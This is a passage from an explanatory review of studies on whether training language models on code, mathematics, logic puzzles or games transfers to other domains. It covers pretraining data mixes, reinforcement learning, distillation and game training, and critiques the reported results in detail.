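Training on code first gave better results than training on mathematics alone on all four measures. The comparison with general text is fairer, because both models trained on 550 billion tokens in total. The model trained on code still scored higher, by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. These gains are small and there was apparently only one run of each kind, so the difference on MATH could be chance.

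Mixing code and mathematics in training gave the worst results when the model had to solve problems without Python. The model trained on the mixture got as much mathematics as the others, so the code again seems to have interfered. The researchers guessed that a 1.3-billion-parameter model was too small to learn both at once.

When the models could write programs to solve mathematics problems, the one trained on code and mathematics together outperformed the one trained on code first and mathematics second, because it had kept its programming ability. In the two-phase schedule, code training raised the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, to 40.0%, but the mathematics phase lowered it to 17.0%. The mixed model scored 39.4%. The better training schedule for mathematics therefore depends on whether the model has access to Python.

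### Separating pure code from code mixed with prose

In all of these experiments, "code" included some ordinary language. Petty and colleagues kept the comments in their code data and speculated that pairing a program with a description of what it does might be important for other tasks. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that such mixtures of code and language explain the earlier gains better than code itself does. Their study is the strongest challenge to the claim that code improves reasoning.

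In one study, researchers built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated two domains that others had often combined. "Code" meant standalone programs and functions, mostly from GitHub, with comments and explanations removed. "Code-NL" meant code mixed with natural language, such as notebooks, question-and-answer pages and web markup. They trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch with and without Code. When they left it out, they replaced it with proportionally more of everything else, including Code-NL.

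The model with pure code was much better at programming, but its average score in mathematics was 14.38% lower. The difference varied by test:

| Test | Effect of including pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| CMath (Chinese school problems) | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |

*Relative changes reported by Zhao and colleagues for their main model.*

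Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and HellaSwag, also fell by a little over 2%. If training on code improved reasoning in general, the model trained on more code should have done better on at least some of these tests.

Because the budget was fixed, removing code increased the amount of data from every other domain, including mathematics. Zhao and colleagues don't give the share of pure code in their mix, but they say general-purpose models typically use 10–30%. If it was 20%, removing it increased every other domain by a quarter. The model without code may have done better at mathematics partly because it trained on more mathematics. The cause makes no difference to a developer with a fixed budget, but it matters for determining whether code and mathematics interfere with each other.

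Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models and say that the same pattern held. It did on average, but the losses were mostly smaller.

| Model | MATH500: with code | MATH500: without | OlympiadBench: with code | OlympiadBench: without | Average: with code | Average: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
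| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 20.1 | 25.1 |

*Scores reported by Zhao and colleagues. "Dense" models use all their parameters for every token.*

In three of the four other models, including code lowered the mathematics average by 3–6%. The published averages show a loss of about 20% for the smallest model, but its individual scores average 24.1 with code, not the published 20.1, and 25.4 without it, which would make the loss about 5%. On OlympiadBench, where the main model lost almost half its score, all four of the others did better with code. The loss on MATH500 is much more consistent, at 3 to 7 points in every model. The experiments are therefore evidence of a moderate loss in mathematics under a fixed budget, and the 14.38% figure may be unusually high.

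Zhao and colleagues also removed mathematics from the mix to test its effect on programming. In the main model, including mathematics raised scores on competitive programming problems by up to 37.11%, so transfer between the two domains looked asymmetric. But it lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will do. The other four models all scored higher on CruxEval when mathematics was included, while their competitive programming scores rose in some cases and fell in others. The effect of mathematics on code is therefore less certain than the effect of code on mathematics.

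Zhao and colleagues infer the benefit of mixed material mostly by elimination. Both models in the main comparison were trained on Code-NL, so the experiment measures what pure code adds to the mixed material, not what the mixed material itself contributes. Their explanation fits the evidence, but they haven't tested it directly by removing Code-NL and keeping the pure code.

### Mathematics that looks like code

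Zhao and colleagues then looked for text that would provide the benefits people had credited to code. They trained a small classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, and ran it on their mathematics data. The classifier had not been trained on any mathematics, so it picked out the documents whose form most resembled code. They call these documents "cognitive scaffolds".

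A typical example contains a problem, a solution in numbered steps with indented equations, and a final check of the answer. The selected documents were more than five times as long as those in the original mathematics data, and had more symbols, more steps per derivation (4.4 versus 3.4) and far more indentation.

When these documents replaced part of the mathematics data, with the total amount of mathematics unchanged, the average mathematics score rose by 17.56%. Scores improved by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K and 2.00% on CMath. Zhao and colleagues suggest that structured solutions hinder a model on easy problems that it could solve more directly. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

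This comparison avoids the main weakness of the code experiment, because the amount of mathematics stayed the same. But it doesn't show that code-like structure was the cause. Longer documents with more complete solutions might help whatever their layout, and the experiment had no control group of equally long documents without the structure. When the classifier labelled a validation sample as code, it was right 99.98% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how well it recognises good reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tried only one level of replacement and don't claim that more would be better.

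The result partly supports the older view. Fu, Peng and Khot thought that something about how programs are organised might help with reasoning, and filtering for that organisation did yield useful training data. But that data was mathematics, so the gain on mathematics tests isn't transfer from another domain.

### Evidence from expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models offer a way to look for competition inside the network. Each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer's output is

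g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + S(x)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two highest-scoring experts, g₁ and g₂ are their weights, and S is a shared expert that processes every token. If two domains use different experts, they should interfere less.

Zhao and colleagues recorded how often each of 64 experts was active while the models answered questions on mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare models trained on different data mixes. The divergence is zero when two models use their experts in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more.

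Removing pure code greatly changed the routing on programming questions, and removing mathematics did the same for mathematics questions. Removing code also changed some of the routing for mathematics, which Zhao and colleagues see as a sign that the two domains are linked inside the model. Removing the code-like mathematics documents had smaller effects, spread across many experts. They conclude that these documents improve reasoning without disrupting how the model divides work among its experts.

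These results are weaker evidence than the test scores. Experts have no fixed roles, so expert 12 in one model may do what expert 30 does in another, and two models that divide up the work in the same way could appear to differ. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much routing varies between two models trained on the same data, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. Removing the selected documents may also have had a small effect only because they made up less of the training data. A change in routing doesn't show that competition between experts lowered the mathematics scores. Disabling particular experts, as Hu and colleagues did with attention heads, would be a better test.

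### Which properties of code matter

Aryabumi and colleagues compared kinds of code by replacing part of the training data in a baseline that used only code from the web. Replacing 20% with markup such as HTML raised language reasoning performance by 2.8%. Replacing 15% with GitHub issues, question-and-answer pages and notebooks raised it by 6.3%. Both changes made the models worse at programming. The reasoning gains support Zhao and colleagues' explanation, since the added material contains a lot of prose. But the baseline had almost no ordinary text, so any source of prose might have helped.

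The largest gain came from replacing 10% of the web code with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had passed formal checks. Language reasoning rose by 9% and programming by 44.9%. The synthetic set had only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have trained on it about six times. If the data was mostly code, this result is evidence against the idea that only mixed material helps. But the dataset is proprietary, and the paper doesn't report how much explanation the problems include.

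Later work has used fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining and so allows many more experiments. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports 3,331 experiments with models from five families. The models were fine-tuned on matching instruction datasets in ten programming languages, including versions in which either the structure or the meaning of the code was damaged. Damaging the structure lowered performance more than damaging the meaning, particularly on mathematics and programming tests. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. Even corrupted code with misleading content remained competitive as long as its surface patterns survived.

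The last finding suggests that the models weren't learning much from what the programs compute. It resembles the experiments with artificial brackets, where meaningless sequences with the right structure made models better at language. But the gains may also come from elicitation. Corrupted code might bring out abilities the models already had from pretraining, yet be useless for teaching those abilities.

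The choice of programming language mattered too. Python was better for reasoning in natural language, and Java and Rust were better for mathematics.

*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) sorted fine-tuning data by length and by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. In 83% of experiments, training on a suitable range of length or complexity gave better reasoning scores than training on a varied mix. This shows that some code is more useful than other code, but the 83% figure probably overstates the benefit of choosing a range. With several ranges to choose from, the best will often beat a single mixed set by chance, and a developer would have to know in advance which range to use.

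### Why the studies disagree

The pretraining studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different claims.

| Study | What counted as code | Comparison | Main results outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Python files | Additive, with no equal-sized text baseline | Small gains in reasoning, large loss in reading comprehension |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Web code and markup; notebooks and forum pages in some runs | Fixed budget | Gains in language reasoning; loss of factual knowledge at high shares of code |
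| Petty and colleagues | GitHub files with comments | Both | Gains in structured output and arithmetic; losses in linguistic and factual tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | Fixed budget, with mixed material always present | Losses in mathematics and smaller losses elsewhere |

The definition of code matters most for the baseline model, which is trained without code. Aryabumi and colleagues made their text-only corpus by removing everything from GitHub and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Adding code to that baseline could therefore restore some material that combines programs with explanations. Zhao and colleagues kept notebooks and question-and-answer pages in their baseline. If code helps mainly through such mixed material, or if a small amount of any structured data is enough, adding code could improve reasoning over the first baseline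 but not the second.

Some of the losses occur because adding code under a fixed budget leaves less room for facts and mathematics, but this doesn't explain all of them. Petty and colleagues found losses when the amount of text was held constant, and mixing code with mathematics lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores even though the amount of mathematics was the same.

The studies also differ in when the models trained on code. Aryabumi and colleagues got their largest gains from models that trained on code early and mostly on text later. Training on code also worked better before mathematics than alongside it. Zhao and colleagues don't report training on code first, so their results don't rule out a benefit from doing so.

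The studies also use "reasoning" to mean different things. Aryabumi and colleagues averaged 11 language tests on subjects such as sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues' main result is about mathematics problems. Even on tests that look similar, scores can move in opposite directions. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) measured how benchmark scores changed with the share of code in pretraining. For models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.94 for HellaSwag and −0.77 for PIQA, which both involve everyday physical situations, but +0.51 for SIQA, which involves social situations. The paper suggests that code contains few descriptions of the physical world. An average over such tests can therefore rise or fall depending on which ones the researchers include. Correlations don't measure the size of an effect, so a strong one can reflect a change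 of a point or two.

All of these models are far smaller than frontier systems. The largest dense model in the controlled comparisons had 5 billion parameters, and some effects of code change even within this range. Including code lowered the average on two sets of school science questions from 41.9 to 31.3 in Zhao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, but from 69.9 to 66.6 in the 5-billion-parameter model. The drop on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, shrank from 5.7 points to 1.8. These smaller drops would be expected if small models lack the capacity for both code and text, but the drop on MATH500 grew from 2.8 points to 7.4. *The Magic Correlations* warns that conclusions about data mixes from small models may not hold for larger ones.

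The size of the training runs may also matter. Zhao and colleagues' corpus had 10 trillion tokens, but they describe training for 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each. Covering the whole corpus would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens, so the models were probably trained on only a small part of it. A frontier model trained on far more data might lose less when code displaces some of its text, since plenty of mathematics and facts would remain. Transfer from code might also shrink, as the benefit of pretraining did for Hernandez and colleagues when there was more data from the target domain.

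## Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, tested in other domains

To test the effect of code in pretraining, researchers have to train a new model for every mix of data. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and needs only thousands of problems, so researchers can train on each source domain and test on every target domain.

When a program can check the answers, the method is simple. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

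advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if the model already gets some problems right, which is one reason to suspect that the method elicits abilities more than it teaches them.

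Reinforcement learning tests transfer more cleanly than pretraining does. All the copies of the model start from the same weights, and training on one domain doesn't displace data from another. The model also picks up few new facts, because it trains on problems rather than text to imitate. Still, researchers hold out the test domains only from this stage, so pretraining may have included them.

### Which domains gain

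In Cheng and colleagues' six-domain experiment on Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables mostly did not. Mathematics and code scores rose much more on easier tests, such as MATH500 and HumanEval (short Python problems), than on the harder AIME24 (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming problems). Training in other domains added almost nothing on the tests with the lowest starting scores, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

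When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model mainly on difficult mathematics problems, it did better on mathematics but worse on code than after training on an unfiltered set. Its AIME24 score was 21.7% rather than 15.8%, and its HumanEval score was 73.1% rather than 82.3%. HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps on the harder set, so the training may simply have become unstable.

Yang and colleagues published starting scores for their four-domain experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, which makes it possible to calculate recovered shares.

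| Training domain | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 9.6 | 21.1 | 2.3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 (37%) | 30.3 (12%) | 5.9 (13%) |
| Science | 62.6 (86%) | 36.9 | 25.9 (6%) | 3.9 (6%) |
| Logic | 60.6 (78%) | 21.5 (43%) | 97.7 | 6.2 (15%) |
| Puzzles | 58.4 (69%) | 29.2 (72%) | 32.9 (15%) | 29.0 |

*Percentage of correct answers, from Yang and colleagues, with the recovered share in brackets. The starting score in each column comes from the run that trained on that column's own domain.*

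The choice of training domain made little difference to performance in mathematics. Even training on puzzles produced 69% of the gain from training on mathematics itself. The choice mattered much more for logic. Training on knights-and-knaves problems raised the model's score on other such problems to 97.7%, while training on any other domain left it between 26% and 33%.

The science column is weaker evidence of transfer than the raw gains suggest. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at 9.6%, which suggests that many of its answers were in a form the grader couldn't use. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored below 25%, so those gains may not reflect any improvement in science. Measured from a 25% baseline, puzzle training recovers about 35% of the in-domain gain, and training on mathematics or logic recovers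 none.

### Does mathematics hurt coding?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Can One Domain Help Others?* with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and the "instruct" model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The mathematics problems came from DeepScaleR, which contains conventional problems, and CountDown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

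| Model and training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, DeepScaleR | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, CountDown | 67.2 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Base, both | 72.0 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Base, code | 50.8 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Instruct, before training | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
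| Instruct, DeepScaleR | 72.6 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Instruct, code | 72.0 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 17.6 | 32.1 |

*Scores in percent, from Li and colleagues.*

They conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and hurts coding. For the base model, the evidence that it hurts coding is weak. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python programs, yet training on DeepScaleR raised one score by 12 points and lowered the other by 26. Training on both mathematics sets together lowered coding scores by only 3 points on average. If mathematics had damaged the model's ability to program, both scores should have fallen.

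A side experiment suggests that the prompt template caused nearly all of the base model's loss on MBPP after training on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Li and colleagues changed only the template around each test question. With the template from training, the model scored 51.8%, down from 64.8% before training. With Qwen's standard template, it scored 64.4%. The instruct model scored lower on both coding tests after training on DeepScaleR, which is better evidence of real harm, though the drop on HumanEval was only 5 points.

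In zebra puzzles, the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Training on code raised the base model's score on these puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, which is 90% of the gain from training on logic-grid puzzles, where the score reached 34.6%. But the same code training made the model worse at knights and knaves, and it added less than a point to the instruct model's zebra score, which started at 31.5%. Most likely the base model could already solve some zebra puzzles but failed to present the answers properly. Changing the template on the puzzle-trained model lowered its zebra score from 30.7% to 0.6%.

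Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found no transfer from mathematics training to zebra puzzles. They tested two publicly released models, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, whose developers had trained Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics. Neither scored above 1.2% on a newly generated set of zebra puzzles, even at 32 billion parameters. Transfer from mathematics to zebra puzzles therefore ranges from none to substantial, depending on the test and the prompt.

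Knights and knaves is a better test of transfer, because the base model started well above zero. In-domain training raised its score to 94.3%, so DeepScaleR achieved 12% of that gain. Yang and colleagues' table shows the same 12% for transfer from mathematics to this kind of puzzle, with a different base model. The share was 17% for the instruct model. Training on mathematics seems to help with these puzzles, but only a little.

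### Knowledge-intensive tasks

Questions about law, medicine and finance require knowing facts and reading documents as well as working through steps. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an observational study and an interventional study of whether gains from reinforcement learning extend to such tasks. The interventional study is much better evidence.

The observational study compared 18 released models with the models they were trained from. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-intensive tasks. Training on mathematics alone was associated with gains of 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in code, and training on code alone with gains of 15.44 in mathematics and 9.49 in code.

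On average, training in each domain appeared to raise scores in the other domain more than in its own. That is hard to believe, and the averages can't settle whether it is true, because the models also differed in starting model, algorithm and amount of data. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domain they had trained on. The average in-domain gain was 2.87 points, but two models from one project, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 25 and 30 points. Without those two, the average change was −0.22 points.

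For the interventional study, Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. Mathematics training improved both mathematics and code, but code training did not improve mathematics. The lowest mathematics change among the three copies was −0.15 points, which must be the code-trained copy's result because the other two gained. The interventional study therefore shows only that mathematics training helps code, and the evidence that each helps the other comes from the observational study.

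The copies trained on mathematics and on code both got significantly worse on knowledge-intensive tasks. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems also got significantly worse on these tasks, although it improved at mathematics. Its reward rose by 71% during training, but what it learned did not carry over to the medical, legal and financial tests. Hu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that such subjects share no common template and that flexible reasoning includes structured reasoning as a special case. A poor match between the training problems and the tests would produce the same result.

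### Is the gain transfer or elicitation?

Yang and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, attribute the pattern to exposure in pretraining. They argue that reinforcement learning draws out skills the model already has in domains that pretraining covered well, but has to teach those skills in other domains. Neither team measured that exposure, but the explanation leads to predictions that can be tested against the data.

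If training draws out skills the model already has, the choice of training domain shouldn't matter much in the domains that improve. The mathematics column of Yang and colleagues' table fits this well, where the recovered shares from three dissimilar sources range from 69% to 86%.

Gains should also be smaller when earlier training has already brought out a model's skills, and the evidence is mostly consistent with this. Puzzle training raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 12 points on MATH500, to 68.4%, almost exactly where the instruct version started. It raised the instruct version by only 4 points. The small model in the interventional study had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, and it gained little outside its training domain.

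Repeated sampling gives a more direct test. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts barely affects its ordinary score, but it has a 64% chance of counting as solved when the model gets N = 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up with the trained one as N grows.

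Given enough attempts at each problem, a base model sometimes matches the version trained with reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7B model on their full set of 92,000 problems from six domains, and its base model matched it on AIME24 at 64 attempts. The 32B base model did not match its trained version. On zebra puzzles, neither base model did, and they take this as a sign of new skill. But the training set included zebra puzzles, so it would be a skill learned from examples in the same domain. The comparison also depends on how randomly the models sample their answers, and a base model that rarely uses the required answer format will do badly however many attempts it gets.

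The best evidence against pure elicitation across domains comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection that the base model could rarely solve. The model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On most other tests, especially in mathematics, its score rose with one attempt but fell with 1,024.

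Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model learned something new, because training may only have made it more likely to give correct answers that it could already give, but rarely. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 per attempt, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also examined how training changed the model's problem-solving strategies. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to tell,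 because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them.

Results on knowledge-intensive tasks fit poorly with the pretraining explanation, because web text contains a lot of law, medicine and finance, yet scores in those domains fell. A narrower version of the explanation can still hold if transfer depends on exposure to worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning mostly encourages a model to write out and check intermediate steps, which does little to help when the model can't recall a fact.

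Hu, Zhu and colleagues instead propose that gains spread between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. To measure similarity, they had one language model solve problems from each domain and another label each step as planning, executing, verifying and so on. The mix of steps differed least between mathematics and code (a divergence of 0.18), more between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks (0.29), and most between code and knowledge-intensive tasks (0.69). This fits the transfer from mathematics to code. But because the measure is the same in both directions, it can't explain why code failed to help mathematics, or why knowledge-intensive training helped mathematics when mathematics training didn't help knowledge-intensive tasks.

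A model's exposure to the test domain during pretraining explains more of the results than the similarity between the training and test domains, though a proper test would need base models that differ only in how much of a domain they saw. The partly trained OLMo-2 models that Mao and colleagues used come closest to meeting that condition, and the results suggest that what a model gained from pretraining can matter more than the content of its later training.

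### Order and mixing

Yang and colleagues also ran sequences of three domains, in which the relative order of mathematics and science decided the outcome for both.

| Order | Runs | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics before science | 6 | 80.5–84.0 | 35.9–39.4 |
| Science before mathematics | 6 | 77.0–79.7 | 26.3–32.4 |

*Range of final scores in percent, calculated from Yang and colleagues' results. The third domain was logic in half of the runs and puzzles in the other half, at any point in the sequence.*

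The two ranges don't overlap in either column, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Forgetting can explain why science results are worse when science comes first. Why mathematics results are also worse when mathematics comes last is harder to explain, and Yang and colleagues don't propose a mechanism.

These results show that a model's earlier training can determine whether transfer helps or hurts. Mathematics training raised the GPQA score of the untrained model but lowered that of the science-trained one. Logic scores also depended on training order. The model scored 87.3% on logic after training on logic, then mathematics, then science. It scored 63.8% after training in the reverse order, even though logic came last.

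Mixing the domains avoids most of this. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, while models trained on one domain each scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1%. The gain in logic is doubtful, because the logic-only model reached 97.7% in Yang and colleagues' training logs, and they don't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues report that training on a mixture of six domains worked as well as training on a single domain or better, but the mixture had 18,000 problems and each single domain had 3,000.

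Some combinations still lowered performance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics and puzzles lowered the base model's average coding score from 67.5% to 44.9%, while training on mathematics and code raised it to 75.1%. Training on all three domains gave a puzzle score 12 points lower than training on puzzles alone. Hu, Zhu and colleagues found that their mixture of three domains lowered the small model's mathematics scores by 3.6 points.

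A training mixture may help mainly because it includes the tested domains. Cheng and colleagues' 7B model, trained on the full mixture, averaged 43.3% across 17 benchmarks, while the best competing model averaged 35.4%. On the two benchmarks outside the mixture's six domains, Cheng's model scored 35.8% and 18.6%, slightly below the 39.6% and 19.8% of General Reasoner, another open model. The 32B version beat its competitors clearly on one of these benchmarks and by a fraction of a point on the other.

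### The same data, different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other domains, one got better while the other got worse.

The Gemma model had already had instruction training and the Qwen model had not, so the difference in their results may not be due to model family. Instruction training alone can determine whether transfer is positive or negative. In Li and colleagues' experiment, code training lowered the base model's scores on MATH500 and knights and knaves by 5.6 and 4.0 points, and raised the instruct model's by 3.0 and 7.4. They found that the base model had picked up rigid formatting habits from the code problems, which stopped the grader from finding its answers to other questions.

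In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues also found negative transfer in one model and positive transfer in another after training both on mathematics. Outside mathematics, the DeepSeek model lost 1.81 points and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 1.41, and both changes were statistically significant. The paper presents the results as consistent because the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was about 5 points for both models.

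Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of how this could happen without any model learning a new skill. In their theory, a model answers a problem by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to choose strategies that worked on the training problems, including on similar problems in other domains. In the idealised limit, the model uses only those strategies, with the same relative preferences among them as the base model.

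Suppose a base model facing a new problem uses algebra 50% of the time, case analysis 30% and search 20%, and that mathematics training eliminates case analysis while favouring the other two methods equally. The model then uses search 20/70, or 29%, of the time. Its success rate rises from 20% to 29% if only search can solve the problem, but falls from 30% to zero if only case analysis can. The same training would change the success rate by a different amount, or in the opposite direction, for a model that initially used the methods in different proportions.

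The theory accounts for mixed results, but perhaps too easily, since it can fit a gain or a loss on almost any test after the fact. It also assumes that the features the model uses to represent a problem stay fixed during training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe their transfer results as compatible with the theory, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Imitation and distillation

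Transfer depends on the training method as well as the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe controlled experiments from 2025 in which Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred more broadly than supervised fine-tuning and did less damage to other abilities.

The newer study used the same mathematics problems as Huan and colleagues, and its results mostly agree with theirs. Supervised training on 40,000 solutions made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse in many domains, but it improved on some knowledge and planning tests, and on GPQA it beat both of the Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to Qwen's own output than to Gemma's. According to the strategy theory, supervised training favours only the strategies in the demonstrations, while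 reinforcement learning favours any that work. If so, how much a model forgets under supervised training depends on whose solutions it is trained on.

On-policy distillation, a third method, is the clearest case in which the teacher matters more than the domain. A student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model indicates whether it would have been more or less likely than the student to write each token. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students this way using only mathematics problems. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the student's LiveCodeBench score approached the teacher's about as closely as it did after training on code problems. Training on code or science problems also brought the student's mathematics performance close to the teacher's.

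Much less transferred between domains when the teacher and student came from different base models. These students improved at code far less when trained on mathematics problems than when trained on code problems. Light-R1-14B was clearly better at mathematics than Polaris-7B, but a 7B student learned less from it because only Polaris came from the same base model as the student.

The content of the problems seems to have mattered little. Students learned as much from mathematics problems that the teacher never solved as from those it always solved. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, training on mathematics problems lowered the student's science score. Li, Kong and colleagues conclude that the student absorbs the teacher's way of reasoning as a whole. But the teacher could already code, so the result doesn't show that practice in mathematics teaches a model to program.

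This broad transfer can cause problems when developers use several teachers. They often send mathematics problems to a mathematics expert and science problems to a science expert, expecting the student to learn both skills. Li, Kong and colleagues found that each teacher also affected the student's performance in the other's domain, so changing the proportions of the mix improved some abilities and worsened others.

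## Puzzles and games as training for pretrained models

A network that starts from random weights and trains on a single game learns little that helps it on other tasks, even altered versions of the same game. But several teams have taken pretrained models, trained them further on simple games or puzzles, and found that the models' mathematics scores went up.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small network from random weights to play Snake and used it to generate game positions for their dataset. This network took in a 10 × 10 grid of numbers and chose one of four directions, so it could not be tested on mathematics. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters that handles text and images, on those positions. This model solved 68.0% of the problems in MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, before any training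 on games, and 71.9% after training on Snake and a second game.

The contrast is less direct than it looks because researchers tested different things in the two cases. They tested whether networks trained from scratch kept their skill at a game when the game changed, and whether training on games made pretrained models better at using knowledge they already had.

DQN agents and language models also learn different things from the reward. A DQN agent maps pixels directly to button presses, so training can only improve that mapping. A language model writes out its reasoning before each move, and reinforcement learning makes successful reasoning more likely. Habits such as listing the options and checking each one could also help in mathematics.

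A pretrained model doesn't always benefit from training on games. When Xie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same Snake data, the model's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 47.7% to 38.0%. None of these studies has compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on altered versions of the same game.

### Snake and rotated objects

In this version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples. The model sees a picture of the board and a text description, and has to name the best next move and the moves that would lose the game. In the second game, Rotation, the model sees two views of a 3D object and has to say whether it has turned by 90° or 180°. The model scored 47.4% on Rotation before game training, no better than guessing, and 71.9% afterward.

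Xie and colleagues then tested the model on seven Atari games that it had not trained on. Its total score over 1,000 steps rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 points of that gain came from Ms. Pacman, where scores are large. It also improved on Space Invaders (from 85 to 280), Alien, Seaquest and Frogger. Its score stayed at −26 on Pong and fell from 9 to 0 on Breakout. The total therefore overstates how general the improvement was.

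The table compares the game-trained model with MM-Eureka, which another team trained on mathematics problems from the same starting model.

| Test | Before training | Trained on Snake and Rotation | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| MathVerse | 49.0 | 52.4 | 50.3 |
| MathVision | 26.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| Geometry3K | 45.6 | 63.3 | 3.8 |
| Super-CLEVR (questions about 3D scenes) | 35.2 | 71.4 | 60.1 |
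| MMMU (college subjects) | 54.3 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 37.0 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

*Percentage of correct answers, reported by Xie and colleagues.*

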